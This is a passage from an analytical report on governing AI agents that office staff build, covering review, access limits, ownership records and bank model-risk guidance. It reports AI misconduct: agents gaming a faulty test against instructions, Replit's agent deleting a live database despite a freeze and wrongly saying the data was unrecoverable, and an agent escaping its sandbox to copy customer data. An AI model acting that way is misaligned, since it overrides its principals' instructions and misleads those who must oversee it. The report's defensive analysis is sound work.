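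How much this helps depends on how often owners renew. Suppose staff build 200 agents a month and each expires after three months. If nobody renews, the organisation will have about 600 agents running at any time. If owners renew half of the agents each time they expire, the number levels off at 1,200. If they renew 90%, it levels off at 6,000, and owners have to make 2,000 renewal decisions a month. With that many decisions, owners are likely to start renewing without thinking.

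Expiry dates can also cause failures. One APEX developer doubted that anyone could still produce the company's short-range forecasts by hand, so switching off the forecasting program because its owner had missed a reminder would have caused serious trouble. Several warnings and a named deputy would reduce this risk. Expiry dates also don't prevent early errors, such as an agent emailing the wrong customers on its first day.

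## Independent checking: what a second person contributed

A second person who looks at an agent before it goes live may catch a mistake that would otherwise reach customers. When software needed a programmer, a second person was involved without anyone arranging it, because whoever wanted a system had to explain it to the programmer.

### One person asks, another builds

Explaining a request to a programmer was often its first test. A manager who wanted a list of late payers might never have decided whether a customer was late after one day or after thirty. The programmer had to ask, because a program needs an exact instruction for every case. Somebody then recorded the answer in a specification, or at least in the code, where another person could find it later. The manager then tried the finished program and complained about anything that was wrong.

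The programmer therefore checked whether the manager's request made sense, and the manager checked whether the program did what was requested. Someone who sets up an agent in ChatGPT does both jobs, so they will probably miss their own initial misunderstandings when they test it.

The programmer also usually had no stake in the answer. JPMorgan's traders wanted a lower risk figure and got their model from a colleague in the same office, but a programmer in a central department earned the same salary whether a figure went up or down. But programmers wanted to finish, so they were tempted not to ask a question that might double the work. They also knew less about the business than the people they worked for, so they could miss a mistake that any accountant would have seen.

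### Segregation of duties

Accountants deliberately divide work so that no one person both carries out and approves a transaction, a rule called segregation of duties. In a typical accounts department, one clerk enters an invoice, a manager approves it, and someone else compares the bank statement with the books. A clerk who invents a supplier can't get the money unless the manager is dishonest or careless. The rule also helps honest clerks, because the manager may notice that a $1,000 invoice was entered as $10,000.

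The split between manager and programmer worked similarly, but much more loosely. An auditor can test segregation of duties by sampling payments and looking for the second signature. Programmers gave no such signature, and nobody expected them to refuse a bad request.

Segregation of duties applies to every transaction, whereas a programmer questioned a system once, while building it. This difference matters for agents that handle money, because whoever writes an agent's instructions decides in advance how it will treat thousands of customers. If the agent can both decide that a customer is owed money and send it, the employee who wrote its instructions has in effect approved every payment. Adding a second agent to approve the payments changes little if the same employee wrote the instructions for both. Someone else has to control either the approval rule or the payments.

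### How many errors a second person finds

People miss many errors when they check other people's work. Across nine experiments reported by Panko, more than 1,000 participants inspected spreadsheets and found an average of 60% of the errors. A single inspector of program code finds only 20% to 40%.

Some errors are much harder to find than others. In one of the studies, experienced spreadsheet developers searched for 14 planted errors, and none of them found all 14. Fewer than 60% caught even the simplest errors, and fewer than 10% caught the three hardest.

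In an experiment that applied the software industry's inspection method to a spreadsheet, individuals found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%. But if each person had a 63% chance of finding any given error, regardless of what the others found, a team of three would find about 95% (1 - 0.37^3).

The shortfall probably occurs because people tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half the errors are easy, with a 96% chance that an inspector finds each one, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. One inspector then finds 63% of the errors on average. Three inspectors find nearly all the easy errors but only 66% of the hard ones, or 83% overall, which matches the experiment. Other combinations would also fit, but in any of them each extra inspector of the same kind adds less than the one before.

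Even a team of three can easily miss an error. If finding one error doesn't affect the chance of finding another, the chance of finding all five errors in a spreadsheet is about 10% for one person (0.63^5) and 39% for the team (0.83^5).

Experience makes little difference to how well people check spreadsheets. In a 1993 experiment that Panko cites, people with more spreadsheet experience finished the inspection sooner but found no more errors. *Spreadsheet Guardian* cites research in which experienced practitioners did only 16% to 23% better than untrained students. An organisation therefore doesn't need an expert in the tool to check an agent, although it may need someone who understands the work. Mary Pat Campbell, an actuary, writes in CompAct (2008) that colleagues may be more willing than the builder to suspect an error, but know too little about the spreadsheet to recognise it.

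The method of inspection matters more. Software teams begin with a meeting where someone walks the inspectors through the program line by line, so they all know what each part is for. Each inspector then reads about 100 lines an hour and stops after about an hour, because people find far fewer errors when tired or rushed. If that pace also suited spreadsheets, each inspector would need one or two hours for the median spreadsheet in the audit of 50, which had 105 or 193 distinct formulas.

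### Building in pairs and groups

A programmer had to read a request and then turn it into something that worked, so experiments in which people build spreadsheets together are also relevant. Panko lists two sets of results from students who worked alone or in groups.

| Experiment | Who built each spreadsheet | Number of spreadsheets | Share with an error | Cell error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
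| 1997 | One person | 42 | 79% | 5.6% |
| 1997 | Two people | 23 | 78% | 3.8% |
| 1997 | Four people | 11 | 64% | 1.9% |
| 2000 | One person | 35 | 86% | 4.6% |
| 2000 | Three people | 15 | 27% | 1.0% |

In a 1997 spreadsheet experiment, working in pairs reduced the cell error rate by about a third, but pairs were almost as likely as individuals to leave at least one error. Another experiment found no clear benefit from pairs, which made errors in 8% of the cells that linked one spreadsheet to another, compared with 7% to 10% for people working alone. That experiment had 44 pairs. Its groups of three did far better, but there were only 15 such groups.

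Campbell writes that groups of four are two-thirds better at detecting errors, while pairs are not significantly better. This seems to misread the 1997 results, in which the cell error rate fell by two-thirds, from 5.6% to 1.9%, among students who were building spreadsheets, not inspecting finished ones.

On this evidence, one extra person is clearly better than none but is not a strong check. A programmer may have been better at noticing unclear requests than these figures suggest, because the students in a pair had the same written problem and the same job, while a programmer had to turn somebody else's idea into exact steps. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, so its value remains a reasonable guess.

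A reviewer also has to act on the errors they find. JPMorgan's reviewers found problems with the new risk model but approved it under pressure.

### AI as the second person

An AI model can read every new agent within minutes, which no human reviewer could do at the rate staff now build them. It can also write and run tests that a busy employee would skip.

The best evidence that AI can find real faults comes from software security. Anthropic's first update on Project Glasswing, which uses an AI model called Mythos Preview to look for security flaws, covered 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as serious. Specialists, mostly from six outside firms, checked them and found that 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. By contrast, *Spreadsheet Guardian* cites a study in which about 90% of the warnings from older, pattern-based spreadsheet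 checks were false alarms. But Anthropic's figures don't measure how many flaws the model missed, which matters more than false alarms when someone is deciding whether to trust an approval.

AI can also help decide what to test. In Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues' *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, an agent reads a program and infers properties that should always hold. For example, sorting a list should never change its length. The agent then runs the program on many generated inputs and looks for one that violates a property. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which are among the most widely used Python packages. The researchers still had to check its findings extensively by hand.

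Many faults in an office agent would be logic bugs, where software runs normally but breaks an unwritten rule about its behaviour. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, such as crashes. Its researchers tried four ways of using AI to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. That is encouraging for an organisation without security engineers, but a model can only infer unwritten rules, and a company's customs may not appear in anything the model reads.

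### Proofs for 123 software libraries

A mathematical proof can give much stronger assurance than a review. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use).

The project began with existing fuzz tests, which run a library on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests can't rule out a crash, because they can't try every input. Anthropic and Theorem instead turned each test's expected outcome into a mathematical statement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement was that the compiled program would exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input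 under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, and a program called Rocq checked every step. The work covered 239 test programs and took a few weeks.

Because Rocq checks the proof, nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning or read what it wrote. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion lines. By comparison, experts spent 20 person-years verifying the roughly 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. But the seL4 proof covers much more. It shows that the code matches its specification exactly, while Claude's proofs mainly rule out crashes. Claude's proofs also apply to a simplified model of a computer running one task at a time, and the libraries may still have other bugs.

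A proof shows that software meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what it should do. It can't show that the organisation asked for the right thing. Even if a proof showed that a refund agent's code never pays more than the price in the order record, the agent could still pay customers who aren't owed anything.

AI can also make mistakes when writing the specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an AI model that had to translate faulty algebra into formal language, in which 3^x = 5 was taken to imply 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model's version required x to be a whole number, but no whole number makes 3^x equal 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

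In another case, researchers asked Claude to specify how Etcd, a database system, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude wrote essentially the textbook description of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100% on grammar but only about 46% on matching the real software. Tolmach and Klaus, who describe these tests, work for a company that sells verification and has an interest in saying that specifications need experts. But other researchers ran the tests, and Keles agrees that people still have to review the definitions a proof relies on.

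### Weak judgement and cheating on tests

An AI reviewer also needs good judgement, and current models fall short of good employees at some kinds of work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard for employees.

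These tasks involved doing work, not reviewing it, so they are only indirect evidence about AI reviewers. But a model that overlooks a requirement while helping to build an agent may well overlook it again in a review. An organisation could keep a model from reviewing its own work by using a different company's model, but the two might still share blind spots because models learn from much of the same text. The calculation for teams of inspectors shows how much less a team catches when its members share blind spots.

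An agent that knows how its work will be checked may also cheat to pass. In Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could respond honestly by submitting correct code that failed this test or by reporting the fault. Writing code to pass the faulty test counted as cheating, and the agent's instructions forbade it.

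When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

These results show that a builder's agent may try to pass a check without achieving its purpose. An organisation can reduce this risk by hiding some test cases from the agent and by not telling it that passing the visible tests is enough. The results don't show that an AI reviewer would start approving bad work, because these agents were writing code, not reviewing it.

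### A refund agent with an ambiguous rule

Consider an invented example. An employee in an online shop's customer service team sets up an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and pays refunds. The employee's instructions are: "Refund anyone who returns an item within 30 days. A manager has to approve anything over $200." The agent has four faults:

- **The 30 days have no starting point.** A customer orders a coat on 1 March, receives it on 9 March and posts it back on 3 April. That is 33 days after the order but only 25 after delivery.
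- **The $200 limit could apply to each item or to the whole order.** A customer who returns three $150 items from one order might receive $450 without a manager seeing it.
- **The agent uses the list price instead of the price paid.** Someone who bought a $100 jacket for $60 in a sale gets $100 back.
- **The rule leaves out payment disputes.** A customer whose bank has already returned the money could get it twice.

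A programmer would probably have raised the first two. The shop's database has separate fields for the order date and the delivery date, and code has to use one of them. It also has to compare the $200 with a particular total. A rushed programmer might not have asked which to use, but would still have had to choose. The employee's agent can run without anyone making that choice, and its language model may interpret the rule differently from one email to the next.

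A colleague in customer service is more likely to remember a customer who was paid twice. But if the team has always counted from delivery, the colleague will read the rule that way and see nothing missing. The colleague may also share the builder's incentives. If their manager judges the team by how quickly it closes complaints, neither of them has much reason to want more refunds held for approval. Someone in finance would be more independent.

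An automated test would catch the wrong price at once if one of the test orders included a sale item. For the $200 limit, someone first has to decide what the right answer is, and the test has to be run more than once. If the limit should apply to the whole order and the agent applies it that way 90% of the time, it has a 90% chance of passing a single test, a 35% chance of passing ten in a row (0.9^10) and a 4% chance of passing thirty. Nobody will write a test for payment disputes unless they have thought of them.

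An AI reviewer asked to list every way to read the rule would probably find both ambiguities within seconds. It might also mention payment disputes, a common problem for online shops. But it can't determine which reading is right for this shop, and may assume a typical retailer's policy, much as Claude gave the textbook description of Etcd's method. It would detect the wrong price only if it had access to the order data or the agent's settings as well as the instructions.

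The table summarises these judgements. They are estimates, not measurements.

| Fault | Programmer | Colleague | Automated test | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the 30 days | Likely | Possible | Only if someone has chosen the right answer | Likely |
| Limit per item or per order | Likely | Possible | Only if someone has chosen the right answer | Likely |
| List price used | Possible | Possible, from sample refunds | Likely, with a sale item | Possible, with access to the data |
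| Payment disputes | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Possible |

The checks work better together. The AI reviewer can list the questions, and someone in finance can answer them and add any cases the reviewer missed, which might take half an hour. The builder can then turn the answers into tests, such as an order with three $150 items that must always go to a manager, and run each one many times. If the builder answers the questions alone, the tests will only check the agent against what the builder already believed.

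## Access: what a system built by a non-specialist can reach

Even after a careful review, an agent that pays refunds will sometimes pay the wrong customer. Its permissions determine how much harm its mistakes can do. If it can only draft refunds, a colleague loses some time correcting a mistake. If it can also edit customer records, it may damage thousands of them before anyone notices.

### From pasted data to live systems

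Most spreadsheets contained only what somebody had typed or pasted into them. Some could query a database, but a program that read from a live system usually needed an account on that system, which an administrator had to create. The administrator could ask what the program was for and limit its access to one table. A busy administrator may have asked nothing and granted too much access, but someone who knew the system at least saw the request.

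This barrier restricted programs more than people. Employees who could open the customer file could always copy it into a spreadsheet and email it to the wrong person. But if they made a mistake in the spreadsheet, the original file stayed intact.

A connector lets a builder give an agent access to an app such as Google Drive without going through an administrator. The builder signs in and agrees to a list of permissions, and the app issues a token, a stored key that lets the agent use the builder's account. Administrators used to decide whether a particular program needed certain records. Now they decide whether the sales team may use Google Drive, before knowing what anyone will build.

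*Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,100 full-time workers by Clutch, a directory of business service providers. Of those who had built an agent, 91% said it had access to company data. This included customer data for 73%, HR data for 49% and financial records for 33%. About a quarter did not claim to know exactly what their agent could reach. The survey implies that 61% of full-time workers have built an agent, which seems too high unless many of them counted simple custom chatbots as agents.

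### Whose account the agent uses

An agent can act through its builder's account, the current user's, or its own. The choice matters most when the builder shares the agent with other people.

Suppose an HR manager builds an agent to answer questions about parental leave and uses their own account to connect it to the department's folder, which also contains salary reviews. The manager then shares the agent with all 300 employees. If one of them asks what a colleague earns, the agent may answer, because the folder checks the manager's permissions and not the employee's. This can happen without a break-in or a mistake in the folder's settings. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has less.

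If the agent used each employee's account, it couldn't answer the question about salaries. It also couldn't answer the question about leave until the manager moved the leave policy to a folder that everyone could open. Sharing the manager's connection is tempting because it avoids that work.

ChatGPT lets builders choose whether an agent uses their account or the user's, but in Copilot Studio an agent with a trigger normally uses its author's account. An agent that runs overnight has no user whose account it could use instead. The agent's access can also grow without anyone editing the agent. If its author is promoted and can open more files, the agent may be able to open them too.

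### Power Apps portals, 2021

Microsoft's Power Apps is a tool for building business apps with little code. Its "portals" put an app's data on a public website, for example so that residents can book a vaccination. In May 2021 an analyst at the security company UpGuard found a portal where anyone could read personal data without logging in. *By Design* (UpGuard, 2021) describes the search that followed. UpGuard notified 47 organisations, whose portals had exposed 38 million records in total.

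The cause was a default setting. Builders could publish a list of records as a data feed, and the feed was open to everyone unless they also switched on permissions for that list. At the trucking company J.B. Hunt, more than 250,000 exposed records contained what appeared to be Social Security numbers. In Indiana, the exposed data covered about 750,000 people and included records of COVID-19 cases. Exposure doesn't prove theft, and Indiana's logs showed that only UpGuard had accessed the data.

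Specialists did not reliably prevent the problem. Microsoft's documentation warned about the setting, so a careful expert could have avoided it. But several government bodies told UpGuard they had missed it in security reviews. Microsoft's own staff missed it too, and one of their portals exposed the contact details of 332,000 people on the company's payroll.

UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft, which closed the case five days later because the behaviour was "by design". Microsoft later made data in new portals private by default. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that most of the affected apps, including all those with sensitive information, were no longer public. UpGuard had contacted many of the owners itself, so the new default was not the only reason. In CRN's *Microsoft Makes Power Apps Changes Following 'Sensitive Data' Exposure*, a manager at a Microsoft partner firm says that sometimes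 "you've got to protect users from themselves", and the new default does protect builders who never read the documentation.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted, 2025

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs the code. The agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025), although Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told it not to proceed without approval. The agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

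The headlines overstated the loss. According to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, the database held executive contacts for an app Lemkin had been working on with the agent for nine days.

The freeze failed because it was only an instruction to a language model. The agent already had permission to change the live database, and nobody removed that permission when the freeze began.

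In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin recalls that the first rule learned from a chief technology officer was never to touch the production database, which holds live data. Although Lemkin knew the danger, Replit's agent could reach that database while still developing the app. An engineer would probably have given the agent a separate copy to work on, as is common practice in software teams, so the same mistake would have destroyed only test data.

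A specialist would therefore probably have helped, but the platform can provide the same protection. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had started to separate development and production databases automatically and was working on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. NDTV reports that he also pointed to backups that users can restore with one click.

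In a case from December 2025, according to the accountancy body ICAEW, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece asked Google's Antigravity, another tool that writes and runs code, to help sort some files. It reportedly deleted everything on a hard drive. Giving the tool access to only one folder, or to a copy of the files, would have limited the loss.

### Apps that showed their data to anyone, 2025–2026

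Lovable builds web apps from descriptions in ordinary language. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports an analysis by the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field, carried out with the newspaper Handelsblatt. The firm found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive and examined the 34,545 that stored their data in Supabase, a database service. Of these, 24,664 (71%) sent database entries to visitors who had not logged in.

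Many of those entries were probably harmless, since a shop has to show its products publicly. It is more worrying that 7,403 projects (21%) had entries that included email addresses. Some of these addresses may have been public on purpose, but the firm also found a forum that exposed more than 80,000 profiles.

Other counts use different definitions. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026) reports that the Israeli firm RedAccess found about 380,000 publicly accessible items on platforms such as Lovable and Replit. About 5,000 of them (1.3%) contained sensitive company information, including medical records and financial data. RedAccess's chief executive said such apps were public by default. Cyberdine Systems' *Grok Build* reports that more than 35,000 apps made with the AI builder Grok Build were accessible without a login, many of them with customer data. It attributes this to the sharing setting.

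An experienced web developer would be more likely than a non-specialist to check what a stranger could read. The founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, wrote none of its code. The security firm Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database, which held 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. According to Wiz, anyone could have used this access to impersonate any agent on the site.

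But none of these counts compares the apps with ones that professionals built by hand, so they can't show how much difference skill makes. Professionals also expose data when they use AI. Corvin (2026) reports in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* that coding agents had put more than 13,000 images in public code repositories, some showing customer records.

Lovable and its critics disagree about who should prevent such exposures. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) describes a flaw in how Lovable restricted access to databases up to April 2025. Lovable disputes the entry, saying that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. That is reasonable when the customer is a programmer, but someone who chose Lovable because they can't program is unlikely to know that there is anything to check.

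### Cases inside companies, 2026

Well-documented cases of harm from agents built by office workers are hard to find. Researchers can scan public websites but not a company's internal agents, and companies have little reason to publicise their mistakes. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that such agents are safe.

The closest cases involve internal tools and the connections between them. WorkOS, which sells infrastructure to software developers, had an internal sales tool that could query customer records. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that an outside researcher's AI agent gained access to the tool on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October. The records included contact details, summaries of sales calls and conversations with customers. The researcher said the agent had left its test environment by accident.

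WorkOS admitted that the tool was reachable from the internet and had weak access controls. The company had plenty of skilled engineers, but the tool was still on an older platform with weaker protections. WorkOS then blocked access from the internet to all its internally developed tools, so this protection no longer depends on whoever builds each tool.

In April 2026 the web company Vercel confirmed a breach that began with a third-party AI tool that an employee had deployed but not built. Alger (2026), in *Vercel Breach Originated From an Employee's AI Tool*, reports that the breach affected a "limited subset of customers".

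When many companies connect the same outside tool, a breach at its supplier can expose all of them. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes how attackers stole data from many organisations through the stored connections of Drift, a marketing tool. In June 2026, a breach at Klue, a sales intelligence software company, exposed customer data in Salesforce, HubSpot and other systems, according to FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*.

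A specialist might also have accepted either product, but might have granted it fewer permissions and would probably have known how to disconnect it quickly. After a May 2026 incident at Composio, a supplier of integrations, Mintlify revoked all its credentials associated with Composio and switched off the affected features.

### Surveys of "rogue" agents

Surveys suggest that problems with agents are common, but the results depend heavily on the question asked. The sponsors of the four surveys below all sell products for managing or securing AI or the data it uses.

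| Sponsor | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dataiku | An agent broke company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers | 31% |
| Cequence Security | An agent acted outside its "intended scope or authorized access" | 65% |
| Zenity | Agents exceed their intended permissions at least occasionally | Up to 92% |
| Rubrik | A "disruptive agent-related incident" | 98% |

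*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the source of Cequence's 65% figure, a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. According to TechInformed, the 65% combines 29% who reported a measurable impact with 36% who caught the problem before it did material harm. The 29% is close to Dataiku's 31%, which also counts only incidents with consequences. Two similar results from different samples don't establish the true rate, but they are a better guide to it than the higher figures.

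Dataiku's figure comes from a Harris Poll of 685 chief information officers in eight countries. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) leads with the British result of 53%. "Went rogue" suggests an agent that defied its owner, but an agent can break company policy simply because its builder gave it the wrong permissions. The British sample may also be small, since an earlier Dataiku survey in the series included only 75 British officers. A sample of that size would give the 53% a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

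In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which Zenity commissioned, 8% of organisations said their agents never exceed their permissions, and 53% said their agents do so occasionally or sometimes. Zenity's chief executive called such violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations" in the Alliance's announcement, a much stronger claim than most respondents made.

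Rubrik, which sells software for recovering from such incidents, supported the survey behind the 98%. All 804 respondents already had agents in operation, according to Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026). "Disruptive" could mean anything from a brief delay to a lost database.

None of these four figures separates agents that office staff built from those that engineers built. Employees in the Clutch survey did answer questions about their own agents, and 49% said their agent had sent something it shouldn't have. But only 20% used agents to draft emails or manage an inbox. Although agents can send other kinds of message, the gap suggests that some respondents interpreted the question loosely.

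### Limiting what an agent can reach

Least privilege means granting a system only the access its task requires. The online shop's refund agent has to read orders and pay refunds. Its builder's account may also be able to change prices and export the customer list, but with least privilege the agent could do neither.

The payment system could also refuse any refund above $200 and stop paying after $2,000 a day. If the agent handles 300 emails a day, it could lose up to $60,000 daily under the first limit alone. The second caps the daily loss at $2,000. Unlike Lemkin's freeze, these limits would hold even if the agent misread its instructions. But a genuine rush of returns would also reach the daily limit, and some customers would have to wait.

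Least privilege is hard to apply because builders often don't know in advance what an agent will need. Connectors may also offer only broad permissions, such as access to all of someone's email. If the agent keeps failing, its builder is likely to grant more access than necessary. In the EMA survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% said they applied least privilege.

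If each agent has its own account, an administrator can switch off the agent without locking out its builder, and the agent doesn't gain access when the builder is promoted. In the EMA survey, 54.5% of organisations required and enforced a separate identity for every agent. But a separate account is still dangerous if it has too many permissions. The HR agent would reveal the same salaries through its own account if that account could open the whole folder.

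Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. An agent that can read customer records and send external email can send those records to a stranger, although neither permission would allow this alone. If an agent can read from and write to n systems, data can move from each system to any of the n - 1 others, which gives n(n - 1) possible routes. One agent connected to six systems has 30 routes. Dividing those systems among three agents, two each, reduces the total to six, but this reduction is lost if the agents pass data to one another.

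Administrators can restrict which connectors a builder may combine. Microsoft's Power Platform, which includes Power Apps and Copilot Studio, lets them sort connectors into business and non-business groups and prevents an app from using connectors from both. Administrators don't have to review each agent, but the groups are crude. Email and customer records are both business systems, so an administrator who puts them in the same group still allows the dangerous combination of the two.

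A separate test environment protects live data while the builder is still finding mistakes. The builder could test the refund agent on invented orders and a payment system that moves no money. But someone has to keep the test data realistic, for instance by including sale items. Once the agent goes live, only its permissions limit the damage it can do.

Many builders never change the default settings, so those settings determine how many builders get these protections. By default, ChatGPT asks before an agent makes a change, but this does little to restrict what the agent reads, and the HR agent could reveal a salary without changing any files.

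## Records and owners: from spreadsheet inventories to agent registers

Permissions limit the damage a faulty agent can do, but someone has to know the agent exists before they can change its permissions or switch it off. Organisations that paid programmers to build a system got this knowledge as a by-product, because the work left a budget line, a specification, a named team and usually a maintenance contract. An agent that one employee sets up in an afternoon may have none of these.

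### What the paperwork was good for

Finance staff who paid for a system every year knew that it existed and might ask whether anyone still used it, though nobody created budget lines to keep track of software. A named team gave users someone to call, and a maintenance contract obliged somebody to fix what broke.

The specification recorded what the system was supposed to do. Without it, someone reading a program that treats customers as late after 34 days can't tell whether the four days beyond the usual 30 are a mistake or a deliberate concession. Agent-building tools can also discard the record of what a user intended. Pentyala found that the conversation in which a Copilot Studio user describes an agent disappears after 22 hours, so the agent may keep its instructions after the reasons for them are lost.

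The old records were often poor, and commissioned systems also stayed in use after the people who understood them had left. In April 2020, as unemployment claims surged, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that the state's systems still used. But New Jersey knew which systems were under strain and what skills it needed, whereas an organisation with an unrecorded agent may learn of it only when customers complain about its emails.

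### When the builder leaves

An orphaned system is one that people still rely on after the only person who understood it has gone. APEX's undocumented forecasting program was close to being orphaned in 1981. An orphaned agent can go wrong in two opposite ways.

If the agent has its own account, it may keep running on outdated instructions. The online shop's refund agent could keep applying a 30-day return period after the shop had cut it to 14 days. If the agent uses its builder's account, it may stop when the IT department closes that account. Colleagues who never knew that an agent was sending the payment reminders won't know why the reminders have stopped.

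Ordinary staff turnover soon creates many orphaned agents. If 15% of builders leave or change jobs each year, 39% will have gone after three years (1 - 0.85^3), so an organisation still using 1,000 of their agents would have about 390 orphans. If each agent also has a deputy who understands it, and deputies leave at the same rate but independently, about 15% of agents will have lost both people by then. Members of a team often leave or change jobs at the same time, so the true figure would probably be higher.

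An organisation can avoid most of this by appointing a new owner whenever one leaves. To do that, it needs a list of who owns what, and someone to check it when an employee resigns.

### Spreadsheet inventories after Sarbanes-Oxley

Companies have had to build such lists before. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of a listed company to report each year on whether its controls over financial reporting work, and requires the outside auditors of larger companies to give their own opinion.

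The Act doesn't mention spreadsheets, but companies calculated many of the figures in their accounts with them. In October 2003 the mortgage company Fannie Mae corrected its shareholders' equity by more than $1 billion after finding mistakes in a spreadsheet it had used to apply a new accounting standard. Managers could hardly vouch for such figures without knowing which spreadsheets produced them.

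In 2004 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers recommended a procedure in a white paper called *The Use of Spreadsheets*. In outline, a company should:

1. List the spreadsheets that feed its accounts.
2. Rate each one by its use and complexity.
3. Decide what controls each rating calls for.
4. Compare these with the controls already in place.
5. Draw up a plan to close the gaps.

The controls substituted for what a software department would have done. Each spreadsheet had a named owner who was responsible for it. Version control kept everyone working from the same copy and preserved earlier versions. Under change control, someone tested an edited formula before others relied on it. People also checked periodically whether the spreadsheet still worked and whether anyone still needed it.

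The evidence on how thoroughly companies did this is thin and mostly discouraging. *Controls over Spreadsheets for Financial Reporting in Practice* (Coster, Leon and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 38 people at US companies that were working to comply with the Act and found problems at every stage of a spreadsheet's life, from design to archiving. Companies making less effort to comply may well have done worse. The large financial firm that Powell and colleagues visited was still calculating tax liabilities with error-prone spreadsheets several years after the Act.

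The Act also covers only financial reporting. A similar inventory at Public Health England would have left out its Excel templates, because they produced no figure in any company's accounts. AIB Capital Markets, the Irish bank division that McGeady and McGouran describe, drew up its own register of only the applications it considered critical. An office worker's agent is likely to be missing from both kinds of list, because it answers customers or moves files rather than producing financial figures, and nobody has yet called it critical.

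### What bank supervisors asked for in 2011 and 2026

Bank supervisors asked for more than a list. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC, the main federal supervisor of national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on model risk management, meaning how a bank builds, checks, approves and monitors the models it relies on. Banks were to keep a firm-wide inventory with each model's purpose, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned checks.

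The guidance had been in force for nearly ten months when JPMorgan approved its faulty risk model. The model had documentation, a known builder and a formal review, so the required records were not enough to protect the bank.

The agencies replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve published the new text as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, and the OCC published the same text as *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on the subject and separate guidance on credit scoring and money-laundering models. The new text is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets.

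| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models | Banks should keep one | Keeping one is "common industry practice" |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for a newcomer to understand the model | "Adequate" |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Simple arithmetic in spreadsheets | No exclusion | Excluded |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
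| Bank that doesn't comply | Examiners could criticise it | No supervisory criticism |

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, generative AI, and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it. Together, these exclusions cover nearly everything an office worker is likely to build, including ordinary spreadsheets, low-code workflows and agents.

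JPMorgan's risk model would still count, because the guidance excludes simple calculations, not everything in Excel. The formula that halved its inputs was simple arithmetic, but it was part of a statistical model. A bank that excludes spreadsheets by file type would be misreading the guidance.

The promise not to criticise banks also has a limit, because a footnote in the Federal Reserve text allows supervisors to act when poor management of model risk leads to illegal or unsafe practices. Another footnote leaves each bank to decide, through its own governance, what controls its AI tools need. A bank may therefore skip the inventory without criticism, but it can still face supervisory action over what an unlisted model does.

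### Whether supervisors should have left AI out

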